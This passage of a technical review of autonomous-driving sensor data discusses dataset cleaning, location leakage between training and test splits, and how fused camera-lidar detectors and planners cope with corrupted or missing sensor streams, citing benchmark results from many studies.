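The nuScenes team wanted camera and lidar to agree to within 15 milliseconds and discarded whole scenes when it could not align the sensors. Fong and colleagues report that at least 99.7 percent of the offsets in the published data lie between −4.5 and 5 milliseconds, and they attribute this partly to discarding those scenes. The team also inspected the calibration of every drive and, where camera and lidar were systematically misaligned, adjusted the stored values by eye until they fitted.

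A car on the road has to handle stretches of bad sensor data that a dataset can leave out. The 100-millisecond delays on the Zoox vehicles were about 20 times the largest usual offset in nuScenes. A model tested only on nuScenes has not been tested with such delays, so its score does not show how well it would handle them.

Faulty recordings need a separate test score, because adding them back into the average would mostly hide their effect. If the quarter-second lidar delay that cut CMT's score from 72.9 to 49.6 occurred 5 percent of the time, the average would be roughly 71.7. That drop is small enough to mistake for noise, even though the detector would lose about a third of its score for three minutes in every hour.

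Discarded recordings are also useful for training. A strict quality filter would delete the small share of late data that made the Zoox detector tolerate late images.

The discarded scenes are unlikely to be a random sample. The nuScenes team judged synchronization by eye from moving objects, and an offset is visible only if something moves, so scenes with fast traffic or sharp turns would fail more often. Fong and colleagues don't report how many scenes were discarded, so the size of this bias is unknown.

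For nuImages, the team picked about three quarters of the images because an image detector was uncertain about them, with a focus on rare classes, rain, snow and night. It then removed some images that were too bright or too dark. The dataset can therefore be used to test a detector on difficult scenes, such as a rare vehicle at night, but not on badly exposed images.

### Two labels for one car

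Cleaning can also mean removing repetition. The front and side cameras in nuScenes each cover 70 degrees but point only 55 degrees apart, so neighboring images overlap by 15 degrees. The rear camera's image overlaps each of its neighbors by 20 degrees. A car in one of these six overlaps gets two labels, one in each image. Zhou, Sattari and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether a detector learns better with only one of the two labels.

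They cropped each pair of images to the shared strip, compared the crops for similarity, and set aside those with no repeated object. For each label of an object that appeared twice, they calculated

completeness = area of the box inside the image ÷ area of the whole box

If the two completeness scores differed by more than a threshold, they deleted the label with the lower score. For example, if a car lies wholly inside the front image (1.0) and 40 percent inside the side image (0.4), the scores differ by 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would delete the side label, while a threshold of 0.8 would keep both.

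After training on the reduced labels, YOLOv8, a standard 2D detector, scored 0.70 mAP50 in the strip between the front and front-right cameras, up from 0.66. This metric counts a box as correct if it overlaps the labeled box by at least half. Two other strips gained 0.03 and 0.02, and the remaining three matched their baselines.

This evidence is thin because the experiment used nuScenes-mini, a sample of 10 scenes and 404 keyframes, and the paper gives no spread over repeated training runs. Gains of this size could be chance. The paper's summary table shows a larger gain, from 0.72 to 0.77, but it compares a figure for all cameras with one for a single camera pair.

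The same test on Argoverse 2, which began with 187,265 training labels, came out differently.

| Threshold | Labels deleted | Recall | mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 0.565 | 0.640 |
| 0.6 | 4.1% | 0.554 | 0.630 |
| 0.5 | 5.0% | 0.557 | 0.622 |
| 0.4 | 5.9% | 0.545 | 0.618 |
| 0.3 | 6.8% | 0.538 | 0.617 |
| 0.2 | 7.7% | 0.544 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 | 8.6% | 0.531 | 0.604 |

Every deletion lowered mAP50, and larger deletions lowered it more. Zhou and colleagues describe these scores as close to the baseline, which is fair for the mildest setting. Every object kept at least one label in the training data. The scores probably fell because deleting a label leaves the half-visible car in the picture, where training treats it as background. A detector that has learned to ignore such cars misses them in the test data, where they are still labeled.

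Zhou and colleagues also looked for repetition between sensors. Objects that both the lidar-only detector and the camera-lidar detector found were mostly close to the car, and removing close-range lidar data barely changed the detections. They conclude that this data is largely redundant and that removing it would reduce computation.

Discarding overlapping recordings may be reasonable for training, where a duplicate example takes up storage and time. On the car, however, the second sensor is a backup in case the first fails, and there is the least time to recover from a mistake close to the car. An experiment in which both sensors work cannot measure the value of that backup.

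### Test drives on training streets

Repeated places cause much larger distortions than repeated objects. The clearest case is online mapping, in which a network draws the lane dividers, road edges and crosswalks around the car from its current sensor data instead of looking them up in a stored map. The usual score is again mAP, but a predicted line counts as correct if its average distance from the true line is below a limit of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 meters.

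nuScenes covers only about 5 square kilometers, and its cars drove many streets repeatedly. The official split assigns whole scenes to training, validation or testing. This keeps any one moment of traffic out of two sets at once, but not the street. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, measured the overlap. In nuScenes, 79 percent of validation samples and 86 percent of test samples lay within 5 meters of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the shares were 45 and 42 percent.

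A network can score well on such a test without detecting the road layout, for example by recognizing a shop front that it has learned to associate with a certain junction. Fong and colleagues mention a lane-layout network whose attention focused on patterns on buildings. Lilja and colleagues show a network drawing a side road that was not visible to any camera and a lane divider hidden behind trucks. The network used only the current images, so it could not have relied on earlier views of either one.

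They then split both datasets by location and trained the networks again. The table gives mAP for two of them.

| Network and dataset | Official split | New streets, same cities | New districts or cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapTRv2, nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| StreamMapNet, nuScenes | 74.4 | 27.9 | 21.3 |
| MapTRv2, Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| StreamMapNet, Argoverse 2 | 60.8 | 52.6 | 46.6 |

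The amount of training data hardly changed, so a shortage of examples does not explain the drop. Even in the last column, the nuScenes test is easier than one in a new city would be, because its test districts are in Singapore and the training data include another part of Singapore.

Even if the new test streets are harder, a later result suggests that this probably doesn't explain most of the drop. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) describes a network that combines aerial images with the car's own sensors. Trained on the official nuScenes split and mapping an area of 100 by 50 meters, it scored 90.1 where the test area lay inside the training area and 39.3 where it lay outside. The second group has at most a few hundred samples, but the gap is about 50 points.

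Repeated frames make it easier for a model to memorize streets. Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many nuScenes frames by adding those between the keyframes, while keeping the number of training steps about the same. This raised mAP by up to 24.9 points on the official split but by at most 0.7 on the split by location. The extra frames showed the same streets from slightly different positions, which helps a network recall those streets but teaches it little about others.

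Leakage can also make a design change look more useful than it is. Teaching MapTRv2 to estimate depth as a side task raised its score from 56.6 to 59.8 on the official split, but the gain was negligible on new streets. The ranking of the networks stayed largely the same, however, so older comparisons still have some value.

Researchers have adopted the stricter split only in part. *MapLightning* uses it by default, with 0.9 percent overlap in nuScenes and none in Argoverse 2. *ReSMap* (2026) reports results on both the stricter and official splits, and warns that overlap may inflate its result of 84.9 on the official one. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents the KITScenes dataset, which keeps its training and validation areas at least 40 meters apart and its test areas 50 meters from the rest. The dataset also withholds the test maps and sets aside scenes where the road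 changed after mapping, so a memorized map gives the wrong answer.

Fong and colleagues defend the original design for other tasks. nuScenes came from a robotaxi company, whose cars stay within a fixed area, and they consider it acceptable, even desirable, for a detector or planner to adapt closely to that area. Their argument holds when the score is used to measure driving in that area, but not when readers use it to predict performance in a new city or in a car that its owner can drive anywhere.

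### Planners that know the route

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found the same overlap in NAVSIM, where 89.6 percent of test scenes lie within 4 meters of a training scene. They trained two copies of each planner, one on the official training data and one on data from separate areas, and tested both on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither copy was trained on these scenes, but the first copy's training data often included the same street from another drive. The last two columns of the table divide the scenes by whether an official training drive had passed within 5 meters in the same direction.

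| Planner | Score, official training data | Score, separate areas | Points lost on streets in the official data | Points lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and lidar) | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF (cameras) | 81.02 | 77.19 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.16 | 89.72 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors, only the car's own motion) | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

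The planners with sensors lost points almost only on streets in the first copy's training data. The planner without sensors, which cannot recognize a street, lost few points anywhere. LTF's gain on other streets comes from about ten Singapore drives by a single vehicle. Most of the lost points came from complete failures, such as leaving the road. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4 to 10.6 percent.

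DiffusionDrive also draws a map as a side task. When trained on the official data, it drew road that no camera could see almost as accurately as visible road, with overlap scores of 0.654 and 0.659 (1 is perfect). When trained on areas separate from the test areas, it scored 0.480 on hidden road and 0.538 on visible road. Dropping the map task from training did not close the gap in driving scores between the two training sets, so the memorizing does not depend on map labels.

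A few months earlier, Löwens and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, that memorized places were unlikely to be the main reason for high scores. When they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data, the model's score on Pittsburgh scenes in NAVSIM's second version rose from 39.0 to 42.7. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh and tested on recorded scenes from NAVSIM's first version, DiffusionDrive and LTF lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in other cities.

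This could be because much of the second version uses artificial images from positions beside the recorded path, where a memorized route may help less. For recorded scenes, Poh and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because they compared the planners on identical scenes and separated known streets from unknown ones. Nobody has yet settled whether the advantage holds on artificial images.

Splitting nuScenes by location, which reduces overlap between training and test data, cut the planner SparseDrive's map score from 55.1 to 22.3 and its object detection mAP from 41.8 to 32.8. Its collision rate rose from 0.08 to 0.79 percent. The drop in detection casts some doubt on the common view, repeated in *MapLightning*, that overlap matters less for detecting objects because they move between drives. But the two splits also have different test scenes, so harder streets may explain some of these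 changes.

### Events and weather that nobody recorded

Gaps also arise when the fleet never encounters a situation, or encounters it too rarely for a network to learn from it. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs for difficult situations such as debris on the road, construction zones and sudden cut-ins. Software selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 percent of those, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03 percent of the total. At that rate, 5.5 hours of randomly chosen driving, the length of the nuScenes dataset, would contain about six seconds of such situations.

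The search rules work on automatic labels, so an object that the labeling software missed cannot trigger them, and reviewers mostly saw only what the search had selected. Xu and colleagues partly make up for this with a category of scenes that people picked by hand.

Collecting more of the same driving is a slow way to capture rare events. *Dash2Sim* (2026) notes that fleets work in a small number of cities and that each further hour is less likely to bring a new rare event. It instead reconstructs scenes from dashcam videos, which come from many more places. People tend to upload unusual events, so these videos overrepresent them and cannot be used to estimate how often anything happens.

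Bad weather and crowds are scarce even in very large collections. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) breaks down the 12.6 million clips used to train a network that predicts how scenes develop. Among the real driving clips, which make up the largest part of the collection, 65.9 percent show sunny or cloudy weather. Night is well represented at 27.5 percent, but 97.7 percent of the clips show few people or none. *PAVE* (2025), with more than 140 hours from production cars, labels the weather only as clear or rain, so those labels can't be used to measure how a model performs in snow or fog.

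A recording can also lack an entire sensor stream. NVIDIA advertises a dataset of 310,895 clips from 25 countries, all with cameras and lidar, but only 163,850 of them have radar. A team that wants to train on all three sensors must either discard the 47 percent of clips that lack radar or train its network to work when radar is missing.

Researchers could improve much of this by using existing datasets. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) counts more than 600 real-world driving datasets published since 2012, now covering nearly fifty countries. Research still concentrates on KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo, which together cover a handful of cities in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Many of the other datasets are small, hard to obtain or unevenly labeled.

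Simulation can supply rare scenes on demand, but only those that someone thought to build. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared recorded Argoverse scenes with scenes from the simulator CARLA. A vehicle pulling out of its lane at an intersection with four road users involved appeared in 8.2 percent of the recorded scenes and 0.3 percent of the simulated ones. The easy case of one car following another appeared in 31.8 percent of the recorded scenes and 42.3 percent of the simulated ones.

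## Does combining sensors protect a model when one stream fails?

A developer who discards faulty recordings may be counting on the vehicle's other sensors to cover for a failed one. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi et al., 2025) describes how the sensors complement each other. Cameras show what an object is, lidar measures its position and shape, and radar keeps working in rain, fog and darkness. A pedestrian in dark clothing at night may barely show in the image but still return some lidar points, while a distant cyclist may return only one or two lidar points but be easy to recognize in the image. A car that combines the sensors should miss an object only when all of them miss it.

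Combining sensors often does not fully protect a trained network when one stream fails, because training favors whatever use of the inputs gives the best results on recordings in which every sensor works. Fused detectors rely mainly on lidar for position, as the tests with delayed or rotated lidars showed, so a network may use images only to refine the result and never learn to detect objects from images alone.

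### Fused detectors on corrupted data

In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) applied 27 simulated corruptions, each at five severity levels, to three public datasets. The table gives mAP (out of 100) on nuScenes for a camera-only, a lidar-only and a fused detector.

| Corruption | BEVFormer (cameras) | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFusion (both) |
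|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 62.8 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 54.1 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 64.4 |
| Random noise in the images | 15.0 | unaffected | 64.4 |
| Part of the lidar's field of view lost | unaffected | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Errors in ego-motion compensation | not tested | 11.0 | 27.6 |

BEVFusion beat both single-sensor detectors in every row but one. In that row, the lidar lost part of its view, and BEVFusion scored 27.2 even though it had six good camera images. BEVFormer scores 41.7 with cameras alone, so BEVFusion would have scored higher if it had learned to ignore the lidar in this case.

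Fusion also performed badly on KITTI when the weather affected both sensors. On clean data, the lidar-only detector PV-RCNN scored 84.4 for cars and the fused detector Focals Conv scored 85.9. Simulated fog cut PV-RCNN's score to 79.5 and Focals Conv's to 44.6. Dong and colleagues attribute the fused detector's larger drop to the damaged images, which a lidar-only detector never uses. They suggest that detectors were more robust on nuScenes because its training data include rain.

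*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) found that fused detectors were more robust to faults in either sensor than single-sensor detectors were. This result depends on the baseline. A lidar-only detector finds nothing when its lidar stops, so a fused detector can beat it by detecting very little. It is more useful to compare the fused detector with one that uses only the sensor that still works, because a developer could install that detector instead.

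Average scores under corruption have improved only a little since 2023. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports an average of 63.1 on a set of nuScenes corruptions, 6.7 points below its clean score. BEVFusion averaged 61.0 on the same corruptions, 7.4 points below its clean score.

### Losing a whole sensor

*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested more severe failures. The table gives mAP on nuScenes. MoME is the team's detector, and UniBEV and CMT are earlier designs meant to tolerate a missing sensor.

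| Detector | All data | Lidar with 4 of 32 beams | Lidar view cut to 120° | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D (cameras only) | 34.9 | unaffected | unaffected | unaffected | 0.0 |
| CenterPoint (lidar only) | 56.2 | 20.9 | 15.7 | 0.0 | unaffected |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 46.4 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 58.8 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 49.8 | 24.0 | 0.0 | 59.7 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 45.1 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
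| CMT | 70.3 | 54.9 | 43.9 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 55.0 | 50.6 | 42.5 | 63.6 |

Six fused detectors, including BEVFusion and SparseFusion, scored 0.2 or less without lidar, even though all their cameras worked. Some of these designs cannot work without lidar. TransFusion, for example, takes its candidate objects from the lidar and uses image features only to refine them, so it has no candidates when the point cloud is empty.

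With only 4 of the lidar's 32 beams, BEVFusion scored 46.4, higher than the camera-only detector and more than twice as high as the lidar-only one. The few remaining points still covered every direction, and the camera images could fill in what the lidar missed.

Losing all the cameras lowered scores far less, and every fused detector in the table still beat CenterPoint, a lidar-only detector. But the best single-sensor model, TransFusion-L (the lidar-only version of TransFusion), scores 65.1 on the same clean data, 1.5 points more than even MoME without cameras.

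A model built to tolerate missing sensors can score lower than a less tolerant one when few frames are missing. In *ModalPatch*, Li, Ma and Li (2026) discarded camera and lidar frames independently at random, so both were sometimes missing at once. With 10 percent of frames missing from each sensor, BEVFusion scored 60.7 and UniBEV 59.7. At 30 percent, UniBEV led by 48.9 to 43.3. Few vehicles lose a tenth of their frames, so a developer who compares average scores would choose BEVFusion, although it detects almost nothing when the lidar drops out.

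Results for the same design can also differ widely between studies. Without lidar, CMT scored 38.3 in tests by Park and colleagues but 0.26 in tests by Li and colleagues, who used the published weights and filled the missing data with zeros. According to Li and colleagues, CMT's training masked only the camera, so the version they tested may never have been trained without lidar.

### Dropping sensors at random in training

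The simplest remedy is to train the network on simulated sensor failures. Some training examples have one sensor's data blanked out but keep their labels, so the network can reduce its error only by finding the objects with the other sensor. Park and colleagues drop the lidar in a third of examples, the cameras in another third, and nothing in the rest. *MambaFusion* uses a drop probability of 0.15, and its detector keeps 67 percent of its mAP without lidar and 85 percent without cameras.

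Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, isolated the effect of this training fairly well. They started from BEVFusion, froze the parts that process each sensor's raw data, and trained the rest of the network on each example three times: with both sensors, with lidar only and with cameras only. The resulting model averages the two sensors' features when both are present and passes on the remaining sensor's features when one is missing.

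| | BEVFusion | SB-BEVFusion | UniBEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP, both sensors | 66.9 | 67.4 | 64.2 |
| NDS, both sensors | 70.3 | 69.7 | 68.5 |
| mAP, lidar only | 56.4 | 64.5 | 58.2 |
| mAP, cameras only | 1.1 | 20.0 | 35.0 |

On clean data, NDS fell by 0.6 points and mAP rose slightly. The lidar-only score improved by 8 points. With cameras alone, the detector went from useless to poor, scoring less than half of BEVFormer's 41.7, possibly because the frozen camera network had learned to support a lidar and three more rounds of training on the later layers could not correct for this. UniBEV, which aligns each sensor's features separately before combining them, did much better with cameras alone but lost 3 points of mAP on clean data.

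Training a model with one sensor's data entirely missing does little to prepare it for a sensor that partly fails. When Essl and colleagues removed most of the lidar's beams, BEVFusion had a nuScenes detection score (NDS) of 30.5, and a version retrained with missing sensors scored 31.9. UniBEV scored 39.8 in the same test.

### Weighting each sensor by estimated reliability

Blanking out a whole sensor is a crude response to mud on one corner of a lens. A finer method estimates how reliable each part of each stream is and reduces the influence of the bad parts. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, built such a system for a network that goes directly from camera and lidar data to a planned path. It works as follows:

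1. During training, software damages the input, for example with a patch of glare or a missing wedge of lidar points, and records how badly it damaged each spot.
2. A separate network for each sensor learns to output an uncertainty value V for every spot, which should rise with the recorded damage.
3. The system multiplies the features at each spot by a gate, exp(−ηV), where η is a learned constant. If η is 1, a V of 0.1 keeps 90 percent of the signal and a V of 3 keeps 5 percent.
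4. A second weight divides trust between the camera and the lidar as a whole.
5. The planner receives the weighted features.

Tao and colleagues tested a fused planner with damaged sensor data in closed loop, on long urban routes in the CARLA simulator. They used a driving score that combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. Their system beat TransFuser, an established fused planner, by 10.5 points with damaged camera data, 8.5 with damaged lidar data and 13.7 with both. Because both systems combine sensors, these results don't show whether theirs would beat a good camera-only planner.

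Bad camera data degraded TransFuser's performance more than bad lidar data did, the reverse of the pattern in detectors. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the model's greater reliance on the camera in cities. A planner also needs information about traffic lights and lane markings, which lidar captures poorly or not at all. Developers therefore can't assume that lidar is the critical sensor and have to test which one each model depends on.

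The sensor weights responded mostly as intended. When damage covered 90 percent of the lidar data, the lidar's average weight fell from 0.25 to 0.01. But the two sensors' uncertainty values are on different scales, so when both sensors were equally damaged, the lidar's uncertainty rose faster and the camera's weight kept rising. Color shifts in the image hardly changed the uncertainty. The experiments were all done in simulation, and the method cannot pick out usable areas when a stream has failed completely.

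Estimating a sensor's reliability is hard. Morales and Habibi (2025), in *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera-Radar Datasets*, trained small networks to sort damaged nuScenes data into 11 noise levels. The networks chose the right level for 62 percent of images but only 21 percent of radar scans, compared with 9 percent for random guessing. The training data came from just two or three scenes, so larger networks with more data would probably do better. Still, a weighting scheme that misjudges the radar this often could give a good sensor too little weight.

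In other tasks, the loss of performance on clean data seems small. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes reliability weighting for panoptic segmentation, which assigns each lidar point to a class and an object. The weighted model matched a strong fused model on clean data and ran six times faster. When sensors failed, it lost 1.2 points, while the other model lost about 5.

### Separate branches that still work alone

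Another approach keeps a complete path through the network for each sensor. MoME has three decoders, which turn features into bounding boxes. One uses only camera features, one only lidar features, and one both. For each candidate object, a small router network uses the camera and lidar features near the object's position to select one decoder. In the same frame, the detector can then use both sensors to find a car on the left and the camera alone to find a car on the right, where the lidar is blocked.

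The router is essential. When Park and colleagues instead ran all three decoders and kept the box with the highest confidence, clean mAP fell from 70.3 to 33.4. Because the decoders had been trained separately, a confidence of 0.8 from one did not mean the same as 0.8 from another. With the router, clean mAP was 71.2, and processing took 274 milliseconds per frame instead of 270.

With all sensors working, the router sent 94 percent of candidates to the combined decoder. With the lidar off, it sent 92 percent to the camera decoder. But in simulated fog it sent 99 percent to the combined decoder, even though fog degrades the data from both sensors. The router had trained only on complete sensor failures, so it probably had not learned to recognize weather.

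*SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) tries to fix this by giving the router a summary of the whole scene, trained on text descriptions of conditions such as weather and time of day. On clean data, its mAP was 71.1, compared with 70.7 for a single combined branch. In simulated fog it scored 69.2, which the paper reports as a 7.8-point lead over CMT. However, Park and colleagues measured CMT at 66.3 in fog, not the 61.4 that lead implies, and MoME at 67.9. By those figures, SARFusion leads CMT by 2.9 points and MoME by 1.3.

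None of these branches helps when both sensors drop out at once. ModalPatch covers short gaps by predicting the missing features from those stored over the last six frames and giving uncertain predictions less weight. It attaches to an existing detector and leaves results unchanged when no data are missing, but it slows processing by about 8 percent on average. With 30 percent of frames missing from each sensor, it raised CMT's mAP from 42.9 to 58.8. During a long outage, it has to base new predictions on earlier ones, and the stored frames don't include objects that appear after the sensors fail.

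### Misses with a shared cause

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 percent of objects, and the car detects an object if either sensor does. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of objects, or one in 10,000. If the misses have a correlation ρ, the probability becomes

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two sensors each miss an object with probability p = 0.01 and their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the probability that both miss it is p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.0001 + 0.00099 = 0.00109, or about one object in 920. That is about 11 times the rate if the misses were independent.

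Heavy rain could easily cause two sensors to miss the same objects. If it rains heavily during 1 percent of driving, and each sensor misses 32 percent of objects in that rain and 0.7 percent the rest of the time, each misses about 1 percent overall. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, both sensors miss the same object about 0.11 percent of the time, and 95 percent of those joint misses happen in the rain. A test drive in dry weather would therefore underestimate the joint miss rate by a factor of about 20.

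Low sun can also affect both sensors at once by saturating the camera's pixels and adding false points to the lidar sweep. The simulated sunlight in Dong and colleagues' benchmark left BEVFormer's score unchanged, so the simulation is probably much milder than real glare.

Failures in shared parts set a minimum joint miss rate that better sensors can't lower. If one power supply feeds both sensors and fails for one hour in every 10,000, it adds 0.01 percentage points to the joint miss rate, doubling the 0.01 percent expected from independent sensors. A shared clock can cause errors that comparing the sensors won't reveal. If it gives camera and lidar data the same wrong time, the two streams still agree, but ego-motion compensation shifts both to the wrong place.

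Researchers have rarely tested combinations of faults. Possenti and colleagues found that earlier fault studies covered them only marginally. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) covers damage to cameras, lidar or both, but leaves several simultaneous types of corruption to future work. When Dong and colleagues added noise to cameras and lidar at once, the fusion model Focals Conv did worse than lidar-only detectors. Adding a sensor that fails for different reasons should give more protection than adding a second one of the same kind. Radar is the obvious candidate for rain and glare, though it would share a power supply with the other sensors.

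### Cameras alone or several sensors?

Some developers argue that a car should drive on cameras alone, partly because of cost. Morales and Habibi describe lidars as expensive, heavy, hard to integrate into existing vehicles and computationally demanding. Cheaper cars can also form a larger fleet, which records more rare events. The better argument is that each added sensor makes the system more complex. It brings another clock and another calibration that can go wrong, and the software must decide what to do when sensors disagree. Suppose each of two sensors independently reports a false obstacle 1 percent of the time and misses a real one 1 percent of the time. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it brakes falsely almost 2 percent of the time. If it waits for both to agree, it misses almost 2 percent of real obstacles. A network such as BEVFusion also performs worse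 when its lidar fails than a network that never had a lidar.

Closed-loop tests give this position some support. *WZPlanner* (2026) reports on 76 scenarios in CARLA, 60 of them in roadworks, each run on a clear day, at foggy dusk and on a stormy night. A planner with cameras and lidar had the highest driving score, but SimLingo, which is vision-only according to its title as cited in *Fail2Drive* (2026), completed the largest share of routes successfully. Accurate 3D boxes may therefore matter less for driving than detection scores suggest, at least in a simulator whose images are cleaner than real ones.

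The argument for combining sensor types is that darkness affects all of a car's cameras at once, and training cannot recover information the cameras never captured. On real night recordings in nuScenes, the camera-only BEVFormer had an mAP of 21.2, the lidar-only TransFusion-L 37.5, and TransFusion, which fuses both sensors, 39.8. In rain, the scores were 44.0, 64.0 and 67.5. Because these recordings show real conditions, they are better evidence than the snow result above, where a simulation cut BEVFormer's score to 5.7. Morales and Habibi found that the top 67 entries on the nuScenes detection leaderboard all used lidar, and that the best camera-only entry ranked 75th out of 338.

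In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) studied 72 ways of damaging camera and lidar data. They first tried them on recordings and ruled out any that the car's computers could not apply in real time. They then damaged the live data in a Volkswagen Passat as it drove along a 450-meter city street. They tested two driving systems, one that steered directly from camera images and one that detected obstacles with lidar and then planned a path. Some image corruptions that barely changed the camera network's output on recordings made the car leave its lane or collide. Damaged lidar data reduced detections more consistently, but the size of the reduction was a poor predictor of whether the drive would fail. The two systems differ in much more than their sensors, and the camera network was small and of an old design. Further training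 on damaged images made that network more robust to rain and glare without harming normal driving.

Combining cameras with radar is a cheaper compromise, and Morales and Habibi prefer it, but there is little evidence on how such models handle failures. Morales and Habibi cite RadSegNet, which processes the two sensors separately and can keep working on radar alone. By contrast, one of the depth-estimation networks described earlier hardly used its radar, so the radar would give it almost no protection if its camera failed.

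The evidence for extra sensors is strongest at night and in rain, but it comes from detection scores, and closed-loop results are mixed. Protection also depends on software that can use each sensor alone. A system can get this without redesigning its fused detector by running a camera-only detector beside it and switching to the camera-only one when the lidar fails. In the tests by Park and colleagues, that would have replaced BEVFusion's score of 0.2 with DETR3D's 34.9, but it requires a second network and a reliable signal that the lidar has failed.

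## How are bad data found before training and while driving?

A car that switches to a camera-only detector when its lidar fails must detect the failure reliably within a fraction of a second, using only the data it has so far. Checking recordings after a drive is easier because people can look at what happened before and after a suspected fault, and a false alarm wastes a few minutes of their time instead of making a car brake for no reason.

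### Checks on recorded logs

*Large Scale Multimodal Data Capture, Evaluation and Maintenance Framework* (Lakshminarayana) describes a routine for checking recordings from cameras, a lidar, a satellite receiver and the controller network. It starts with the file size, because a fixed set of sensors produces a predictable amount of data, here about 60 gigabytes for two minutes of driving. One example recording lasts 101.5 seconds and is 48.6 gigabytes, about 4 percent less than expected. A 16-beam lidar would account for only about 2 percent of the data, so a recording with no lidar data could pass the file size check.

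The next check compares each stream's message rate with its setting. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) describes a small test vehicle that was set to record ten images a second but recorded only 7.5 to 7.9. The radio link lost only about 1 percent of messages, so the frame-selection software probably dropped most of the missing images. The images were about 130 milliseconds apart on average, so a program that assumed 100 milliseconds would overestimate speeds calculated from them by about 30 percent.

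A low frame rate does not always mean a fault. The cameras that Fridman and colleagues used can drop from 30 to 15 images a second in low light. A strict frame-rate check would reject those night drives and leave too few dark scenes in the training data.

An average rate also does not show short interruptions, so software looks for gaps between messages. Lakshminarayana flags any gap above 150 milliseconds in sensors that record at least ten times a second. That limit catches one missing sweep from a lidar that makes ten a second. But it misses one lost image from a camera that takes 15 a second, or three lost in a row from a camera that takes 30, because each leaves a gap of only 133 milliseconds. A limit based on each stream's own interval would catch both. Recording can also cause gaps. On the off-road research truck described in *AlphaTruck* (2026), recording every stream overloaded the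 onboard computers and made sensor drivers fail.

Software can check for timestamps that run backwards. *CPSLint* (2025), a paper on a language for validating data from industrial machines, distinguishes two ways rows can end up in the wrong order. If the rows keep their original timestamps, the check finds the error, and sorting the rows by timestamp repairs it. If the logger gives the shuffled rows new, rising timestamps, the check passes and the true order is lost. Jumps in a quantity that should change smoothly, such as speed, may still reveal the problem.

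Software finds frozen frames by comparing each frame with the previous one. *A Practical Proprioceptive Data Collection Utility for the Unitree GO1* (2026) applies this check to 51 recordings from a four-legged robot. About 90 percent of the rows matched the previous row in all 73 sensor channels. The robot typically sent 50 new states a second, which implies that the logger wrote about 500 rows a second. A check that only counted rows would probably have passed even the worst recording, in which new states arrived nine times a second. Two other recordings contained stalls of 10.5 and 49.4 seconds. The logger had not saved the network's error counters, so nobody can tell whether the network lost the data or a computer stopped.

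Comparing consecutive readings can reveal a frozen sensor because noisy measurements almost never repeat exactly. The comparison is less useful for a parked car's speed signal, which is correctly zero in every message. It would miss a camera image in which only the lower half has frozen, unless the software compares the image in parts.

Limits on each value catch impossible readings, such as an engine speed of 47,115 caused by reading two bytes in the wrong order. They miss errors that produce plausible values, such as a speed that is 2 percent too high. Missing data can also look valid if software fills the blanks with zeros, because zero is a valid speed. Widmer and colleagues avoid this by marking unavailable values with a dash.

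The last automatic check compares two measurements of the same motion. Lakshminarayana plots vehicle speed against engine speed, which should fall together as the car stops. This exposes a frozen or garbled signal but not a small scale error, because a scale error doesn't change the shape of either curve. Satellite speed is a better reference. At highway speed, a 2 percent scale error is about 20 times the satellite error on the Canadian car, but at walking pace it is too small to distinguish from the noise. The comparison also doesn't show which signal is wrong.

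People look at the images after these checks. Lakshminarayana's reviewers play the video at ten times normal speed and then inspect a still image every 10 percent of the recording. Video recorded at 15 images a second would then play at 150 a second, and many screens show only 60, so some images would not appear. The still images would include a one-second corruption in a 100-second recording only about one time in ten.

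Some flagged recordings can be saved. Fridman and colleagues recovered some timestamps from other files and treated the failure of a nonessential part, such as the audio, as repairable. But they deleted a trip if somebody had unplugged a camera.

### How the nuScenes team checked its data

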